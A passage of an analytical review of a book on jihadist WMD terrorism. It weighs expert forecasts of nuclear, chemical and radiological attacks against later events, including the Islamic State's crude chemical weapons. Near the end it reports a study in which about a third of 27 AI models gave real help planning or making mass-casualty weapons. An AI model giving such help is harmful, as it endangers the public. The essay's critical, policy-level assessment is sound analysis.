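Chechen-led jihadists in Russia had more direct access to possible targets. Blair reported that suspicious people allegedly linked to Chechen militants scouted warhead sites in 2001, and that suspected militants tried to break into one in 2002 and 2003. He cited Ferguson's chapter for evidence that Russian jihadists were intent on acquiring nuclear materials and weapons, but found no public evidence that any Russian nuclear weapon had reached the black market.

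In November 2007, a suicide bomber killed eight people at a Pakistani air base that probably housed partly assembled nuclear weapons. Blair thought the bomber's immediate aim was to kill people and cause chaos, but he said such attacks might also be meant to weaken the military's ability to defend nuclear sites.

### Would a state supply the weapon?

Nine states had nuclear weapons when Blair wrote, and he considered it highly unlikely that any of them would willingly give one to jihadists. He worried more about theft, especially in Russia, where corruption was widespread. But Russian security had improved greatly since 1994, and more than half of the warhead sites had received upgrades through joint work with other countries.

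Pakistan was the hardest case for Blair's argument because jihadist groups operated there and had sympathizers in the army and intelligence services. Blair wrote that Pakistan was believed to store the nuclear cores, the other weapon components and the delivery vehicles separately, with as many as 10,000 troops guarding the nuclear parts. Pakistan also screened the staff closely and required two or three people to act together. Islamist parties had little support among the officers who held real power, and those officers benefited from their ties with the United States. Blair therefore considered the theft of fissile material a greater danger than the theft or gift of a complete weapon.

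He also thought people drew the wrong lesson from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad. Khan's known customers were states, and they mostly bought equipment for enriching uranium, which requires an industrial program that no jihadist group had. There was no evidence that his network had dealt with terrorists.

North Korea had sold missiles, smuggled drugs and armed several militant groups, so a nuclear sale seemed consistent with its past conduct. In 2005 it warned that it might transfer weapons to terrorists "if driven into a corner." Blair still rated the risk low, because no one had produced evidence that North Korea had ever tried to sell nuclear material to terrorists and because it valued its weapons as a deterrent and a bargaining chip. A North Korean official also told a visiting American scientist that the country would not give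 such weapons to al-Qaeda, but this is weak evidence because a government planning a secret sale would say the same thing.

Iran had no nuclear weapon, but Blair expected that in three to seven years it would be able to build one within months of deciding to. He thought the only jihadist groups it might plausibly arm were Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Lebanese Shi'i movement Hizballah, but he could not see what Iran would gain by doing so. If it had a bomb, it could threaten its enemies directly, and if a proxy used one, the attack would almost certainly be traced to Iran and lead to its destruction. Blair thought Iran's leaders were rational enough to see this.

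His reasoning is persuasive as long as a government expects to survive, but weaker for one that already faces destruction and so has less to fear from retaliation. Blair allowed for this in Iran's case, saying a transfer would be plausible only if its leaders feared for the nation's existence during an invasion. He also worried that North Korean warheads might disappear if the regime collapsed.

### The black market

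Most of the 83 specialists surveyed in 2005 thought terrorists would most likely get a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, on the black market. Blair found little evidence that terrorists were buying there. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, recorded sixteen trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium from 1993 through 2006. Only a few involved kilograms of material, and none of those had occurred since the 1990s. Almost all the known thieves and smugglers wanted money. Three trafficking cases since 2001 had shown a possible link to terrorists, but a leading expert cautioned that the connection "really doesn't exist at this point."

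Blair cautioned that the drop in large seizures might mean either that security had improved or that smugglers had become better at avoiding arrest. A small seizure might be all a thief had, or a sample from a larger stock. The official figures were also incomplete, since Russia had confirmed to the agency only a third of the smuggling incidents that Russian media reported from 1993 to 2005.

### Were jihadists "closer than ever"?

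Blair thought four factors would affect whether jihadists eventually succeeded. The first was the amount of fissile material and how well it was protected. The world had as much as 2,000 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 500 of separated plutonium. The uranium stockpile was shrinking, but civilian stocks of plutonium were growing. The second was the number and security of finished weapons. Many countries had fewer weapons than before, but India, Pakistan and China were adding to theirs. The third was the spread of nuclear weapons or know-how to more states, which he expected to happen, probably in the Middle East. The fourth was the number of jihadists. He thought their chances would rise if their numbers held steady or grew, and he feared that experienced fighters would leave Iraq and carry out attacks elsewhere.

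Blair ended the chapter by recalling that Tenet had believed al-Qaeda was on the verge of a nuclear capability in December 2001, and wrote that seven years later jihadists were "closer than ever."

The attempts Blair describes do not support that conclusion. The most worrying contacts took place in 2000 and 2001, when al-Qaeda had a friendly government, a secure base and access to people who had worked on a real nuclear program. The invasion of Afghanistan removed the government and the base, and exposed the scientists. For later years, he cites reports of failed purchases, attempted break-ins and an unconfirmed claim that a Central Asian weapons expert had joined al-Qaeda. He identifies no material or facility that put jihadists closer to a bomb in 2008 than in 2001.

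His conclusion therefore rests mainly on what he expected to happen next. Even if he was right that the danger would grow, that would not show jihadists had already moved closer. The trends he described were also mixed, because he thought security was generally improving even as some stockpiles grew. New nuclear states would increase the risk of theft, but his own argument about Iran suggests they would have strong reasons not to give weapons away. Veterans of Iraq would bring experience with explosives, which is of limited use to a group without fissile material.

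Blair cautioned against taking comfort from past failures. He quoted Ackerman's warning that terrorists adapt and persevere, so an assessment should not assume that their abilities will stay the same. A single success could also be catastrophic, even after many failures. These are good reasons to guard nuclear material carefully, but they do not show that jihadists were getting closer to succeeding.

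Blair offered several possible explanations for why jihadists had failed: better security than people assumed, a weak or nonexistent black market, too few resources or, in al-Qaeda's case, too many projects at once. If security was the main obstacle, the improvements in Russia were making a bomb harder to get. If al-Qaeda had taken on too many projects, a more focused group might do better even if stockpiles never grew. Blair did not say which explanation he thought most likely.

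## How serious did the book judge the threat to be, and how has that judgment fared?

Blair's claim that jihadists were "closer than ever" to a nuclear weapon was one author's judgment. For his chapter on the future of the threat, Ackerman sought a group's judgment through a Delphi survey of experts, which he ran from January to March 2008. The book lists the participants and includes their instructions.

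The experts see the group's answers between rounds, so someone with an unusual estimate can move toward the others or stick to it. This helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. But later rounds don't necessarily add new evidence about terrorists, so a panel can also converge on a shared mistake.

In *Nuclear Terrorism*, his testimony to a Senate committee on April 2, 2008, Ackerman reported that almost three-quarters of the experts thought Sunni jihadists were the most likely of 13 types of actor to carry out a catastrophic WMD attack within ten years. This ranking did not show how likely they thought such an attack was.

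Ackerman also told the senators that 79% of experts thought terrorists were likelier than governments to be responsible if anyone used nuclear weapons before 2015. That figure comes from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), by Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and not from the Delphi study. Ackerman said only that his own recent work supported it. In Lugar's survey, 67 of 85 respondents chose terrorists, but the question assumed that a nuclear attack had occurred, so it also left open how likely an attack was.

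Ackerman declined to put his own number on the danger but cited other people's estimates, which ranged from 1% to more than 50%. He thought nuclear weapons would not be most terrorists' first choice, or perhaps even their twentieth, and that the chance of a nuclear explosion in Washington the next morning was barely above zero. But he called the prospect of a nuclear attack on American soil within the next quarter century "real and growing." That period runs until 2033, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

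Ackerman expected the danger to grow partly because technical knowledge was spreading. Salama had found that a jihadist nuclear manual from 2005 was clearly better than those of the two previous years, although it was still full of errors and useless for building a working weapon. Ackerman also thought jihadists were becoming more willing to kill on a vast scale. In 2002 a spokesman for bin Laden claimed the right to kill four million Americans, and on Ackerman's reading al-Fahd raised the figure to ten million a year later. But neither trend would give a group fissile material, and Ackerman called producing it the one insurmountable obstacle for terrorists.

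### What were the experts' numbers worth?

Lugar did ask for probabilities. He sent his questionnaire to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 and got 85 back, including answers from Ferguson and Moodie, who later wrote chapters of the book. He warned that it was not a scientific poll. The respondents gave these estimates for the following ten years:

| Event | Median estimate | Average estimate |
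|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack anywhere, by anyone | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

None of these events happened by 2015, unless one counts the chlorine bombings in Iraq, where the explosions caused almost all the deaths. That does not make each estimate wrong, since an event with a 20% chance of happening should fail to happen four times out of five.

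Lugar's combined figure did worse. He put the risk of some kind of WMD attack over ten years at as much as 70%, but acknowledged that he could not calculate it properly because the four risks were not independent. If they had been, the median answers would imply a combined risk of about 67%. But a single cause, such as a government losing control of its weapons or the emergence of a capable group, could raise several of the risks together. The chance of at least one attack would then be below 67%, possibly not much above the 40% for a dirty bomb alone.

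Four years after the survey came out, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the five-year estimates to prove valid. As a criticism of the separate estimates, this was a little unfair, because their medians were only 10% to 25%, but Lugar had put the combined five-year risk as high as 50%.

Carl Bialik of *The Wall Street Journal* had raised a different objection as soon as the survey appeared. He argued that arms experts are naturally biased toward overstating risk, because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable, and that politicians who commission such surveys want alarming results. An appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) lists his article among dozens of works that discuss or cite the survey. Several of these works misreported the numbers.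 Lugar had asked about attacks anywhere in the world, but a nursing thesis reported the nuclear estimate as a nearly 30% chance of an attack on American soil, and a report for Congress made the same mistake with the dirty-bomb estimate.

Results also depend on who is on the panel. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes a later Delphi survey of 59 experts, in which those trained as biologists often thought biological attacks less likely than the others did. A panel with more biologists might therefore have rated such attacks as less likely, even with the same evidence.

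A more basic difficulty is that nobody can check such forecasts against past cases. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded that it is impossible to validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never occurred. The panel thought it might be possible to extrapolate from smaller, more frequent attacks, and on that basis it calculated, with caveats, about a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 somewhere in the world within ten years.

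The political scientist John Mueller's *Terror predictions* (2012) is a long collection of failed warnings. It begins in 1974 with the physicist Theodore Taylor, who said that in another ten or fifteen years it would be too late to solve the problem of homemade atomic bombs. It also includes a remark, attributed to President Clinton by the counterterrorism official Richard Clarke, that there was a 100% chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years. Mueller chose the entries, so the list cannot show how good experts are on average, but it does show that respected people had been predicting imminent catastrophe for decades before the book appeared in 2009.

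### What did the book propose to do about it?

The first of the four countermeasure chapters, by Murch and Tamsett, is on early warning. In his testimony, Ackerman complained that efforts to identify likely attackers often got far less attention and money than new technology for detecting radioactive material. He wanted a permanent program to assess which groups were most dangerous, partly because American intelligence agencies had reportedly known nothing about Aum Shinrikyo when it attacked the Tokyo subway.

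Brad Roberts's chapter on deterrence has the same title as a paper he published at the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2007. Ackerman cited that paper on "deterrence by denial." Terrorists willing to use a nuclear weapon may not fear retaliation, but they may still decide against an attack if they expect it to fail or achieve none of their aims.

Ackerman thought governments could also deter the people terrorists depend on. Because terrorists cannot produce fissile material, they need help from an official, an insider at a nuclear facility or a smuggler, unless they attack a storage site. Such helpers usually have more to lose than a suicide bomber. Ackerman noted that even serious nuclear smugglers had received sentences of less than ten years, which was a weak deterrent.

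Finlay and Tamsett wrote about denying jihadists access to the weapons. In an earlier report, Finlay had urged the United States to speed up its threat-reduction programs, which he considered cost-effective. Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn had created the best known of these in 1991 to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. By 2005, according to Lugar, it had helped eliminate 6,624 nuclear warheads and remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

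Patrick Roberts wrote about limiting the damage when prevention fails. In 2005, Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger found that most countries had no comprehensive plan for a dirty-bomb attack that covered public education, training for emergency workers and agreed limits on contamination. Such preparation is useful even if the forecasts are too gloomy, because it does not depend on knowing who will attack or when. It also makes the most difference in small attacks, where fear and confusion can do more harm than the weapon.

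### Was a WMD attack more likely than not by 2013?

Ackerman and Tamsett described the threat as "very real." The postscript discusses *World at Risk*, a report that a US government commission released in December 2008. The commission warned that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Ackerman and Tamsett called this a "sober assessment" and said the commission had independently reached many of the book's findings.

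Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. It did under the definition in American criminal law. In April 2013, two brothers attacked the Boston Marathon with pressure-cooker bombs, and prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction.

The forecast also came true if any CBRN attack counts, however small. The same month, a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama, a senator and a local judge, although his motive was apparently a personal feud. But a forecast that broad had little value, because it was very unlikely that five years would pass without a single attack. Ackerman and Jacome count 517 cases between 1990 and 2016, or about 19 a year, although these include plots.

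The forecast failed by the editors' own September 11 threshold. The Syrian government carried out the mass-casualty chemical attacks in this period, using sarin against its own people in 2013. As of 2018, Ackerman and Jacome knew of no unequivocal WMD attack by a non-state actor.

One miss is weak evidence against a forecast of "more likely than not," since a forecaster who gives an event a 55% chance also gives a 45% chance that it won't happen. The years after 2013 provide stronger evidence. If the chance of an attack had been 50% in every five-year period, the chance of no attack between the end of 2008 and late 2026 would have been less than one in ten. Either the world was quite lucky or the risk was lower than the commission thought, at least for most of that time.

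The commission had qualified its forecast with the words "unless the world community acts decisively." Governments improved nuclear security and American forces killed many of al-Qaeda's leaders, so a defender of the forecast could say that these efforts prevented the attack. Without a way to tell whether the world had acted decisively enough, nothing that happened by 2013 could have proved the commission wrong.

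The postscript was also more alarming than some of the editors' other writing. *Profiling the WMD Terrorism Threat* (Bale and Ackerman, 2009) repeated almost word for word the view from Bale and Ackerman's 2005 report that incidents had not increased sharply but signs of planning were growing. Ackerman's testimony had carefully distinguished what terrorists wanted from what they could do. The 2013 deadline that he and Tamsett endorsed was a much more specific prediction than either of these works contained.

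### How did readers receive the book?

The publisher's page for Ackerman and Tamsett quotes three favorable reviews. Books-On-Line called the book detailed and well thought out, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, called it a "seminal resource." Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so they are a poor guide to the book's overall reception.

The third notice, from the website SirReadaLot.org, is even less useful. It praises the book for adding "a heightened level of sophistication to our understanding" of jihadist WMD terrorism. The same words appear in the promotional description that START posted, so the reviewer probably copied them. Melley's 2018 review is a better source, but it covers only Bale's chapter, in a later collection.

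Later scholars mostly used individual chapters of the book. Ackerman, who co-edited it, and Jacome cite the introduction for its definition of WMD and draw on the chapters by Bale, Loeb, Ferguson, and Asal and Rethemeyer. Baxter and colleagues, who had no such connection to the book, found that most of the works they collected repeat the results of Lugar's survey uncritically. They list Blair's chapter among the few that questioned the survey, because he found little evidence for the black market that most respondents feared.

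Leitenberg made the harshest criticism in 2018. He attacked Graham Allison, a political scientist who had put the chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years at more than 50%, and wrote that Lugar and Ackerman had released surveys of "supposedly 'informed' persons." He did not name the book but was probably referring at least partly to its Delphi survey. He argued that analysts after 2001 had worked in an atmosphere of apprehension that "essentially fed on itself," and he judged the current threat to be very low for all four types of weapon.

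This is a strong criticism of the postscript and of Lugar's combined estimate, but it is less damaging to the Delphi result that Ackerman gave the Senate, which was about who was most likely to attack. Religious extremists accounted for 31% of the CBRN cases Ackerman and Jacome counted from 1990 to 2016, but 71% of those from 2012 to 2016. Not all of these extremists were jihadists, and none of the attacks was catastrophic, but the experts' judgment was reasonable.

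### What did the Islamic State manage to do?

The Islamic State was the hardest test of the fears raised in the book, because it had far more resources than al-Qaeda ever had. At its height, it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled a population larger than New York City's, which it could tax at will.

The Islamic State began using chlorine and industrial chemicals in bombs in 2014. The next year it produced sulfur mustard, a chemical warfare agent that blisters the skin and lungs. Leitenberg considers this the first time a non-state group had made such an agent since Aum Shinrikyo made sarin more than two decades earlier. Control of Mosul, a large city, probably helped by letting the group work without interference. But the mustard was of poor quality and production was slow. The group did not keep its promise to use chemical weapons steadily in the defense of Mosul.

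Leitenberg cites a private count of 76 reported chemical attacks by the Islamic State up to October 2017, of which 17 involved mustard. He says that the attacks caused very few casualties and no reported deaths, and that the count may be much too high because both the group and the Syrian government had reasons to exaggerate it.

Two powerful radioactive sources from a Mosul hospital were in storage on the city's university campus throughout the Islamic State's occupation. According to Leitenberg, the group did not know they were there and never tried to get them. This suggests that radiological weapons were not a high priority for the group, since it controlled the city and could have searched it.

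The journalist Peter Bergen concluded in September 2026 that terrorists since September 11 had produced only crude unconventional weapons that killed few people. Attempts to use ricin almost always failed. By contrast, in 2016 a man with no terrorist training, inspired by the Islamic State, shot 49 people dead at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters had killed. The book was right to expect jihadists to keep trying to acquire CBRN weapons, and the Islamic State went further with chemical agents than al-Qaeda had. But attacks with such weapons still fell far short of causing mass casualties.

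### Did Ackerman change his mind?

In *Jihadists and WMD*, published five years after the book, Ackerman and Pereira counted more than 50 reported attempts over two decades by al-Qaeda and its affiliates to acquire, produce or use CBRN weapons. That is good evidence of interest, but the attempts achieved little, which also suggests how hard the task was.

By 2018, Ackerman was putting more weight on the difficulty of acquiring these weapons. He and Jacome wrote that some of the hype about WMD terrorism was "overblown" and that a true weapon of mass destruction was probably out of terrorists' reach in all but a few situations. Terrorists might release toxic chemicals or highly radioactive material from an existing site near a city or, in a very unlikely stroke of luck, get a working nuclear or biological weapon from a state's arsenal. Ackerman and Jacome thought existing security measures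 could prevent both if governments maintained them.

They did not think the threat was shrinking, however, partly because cases had become more sophisticated. Researchers rated 47% of cases before 2011 as being of high concern, and 70% of those since. But the number of recorded cases fell from nearly 22 a year between 1990 and 2011 to fewer than eight a year between 2012 and 2016, when there were only 38 in total. The yearly number of high-concern cases may therefore have fallen by about half, even though their share rose. The data may also be incomplete, since 38 cases worldwide is only half the private count for the Islamic State alone.

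They worried most that smaller and cheaper equipment, ready-made laboratory kits and online education could give more people abilities that had once required a large team of specialists. A technology becomes a threat only when some group notices it, wants it and manages to use it, so they advised governments to watch the few groups likely to do all three. They also feared that a single successful attack would encourage imitators by proving it could be done. In 2008 Ackerman had already raised similar concerns about technology and the spread of knowledge, so his views changed less than the contrast with the postscript suggests.

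Bergen thinks artificial intelligence and synthetic biology may now be lowering the barriers. He cites a July 2026 study by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, in which about a third of 27 AI models gave real help with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack. In another study, former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, said they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction. According to Leitenberg, Aum's and al-Qaeda's anthrax programs both failed because they lacked a dangerous strain and competent scientists. AI could supply some of the missing competence and perhaps eventually the missing strain, since Stanford scientists announced in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none harmful to people. Making a new virus still takes a specialized laboratory, and terrorists usually prefer weapons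 they know will work. Bergen finds the current warnings more credible than those before the Iraq war because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. But Bialik's point about arms experts also applies to AI companies, which may gain when people believe their products are powerful.
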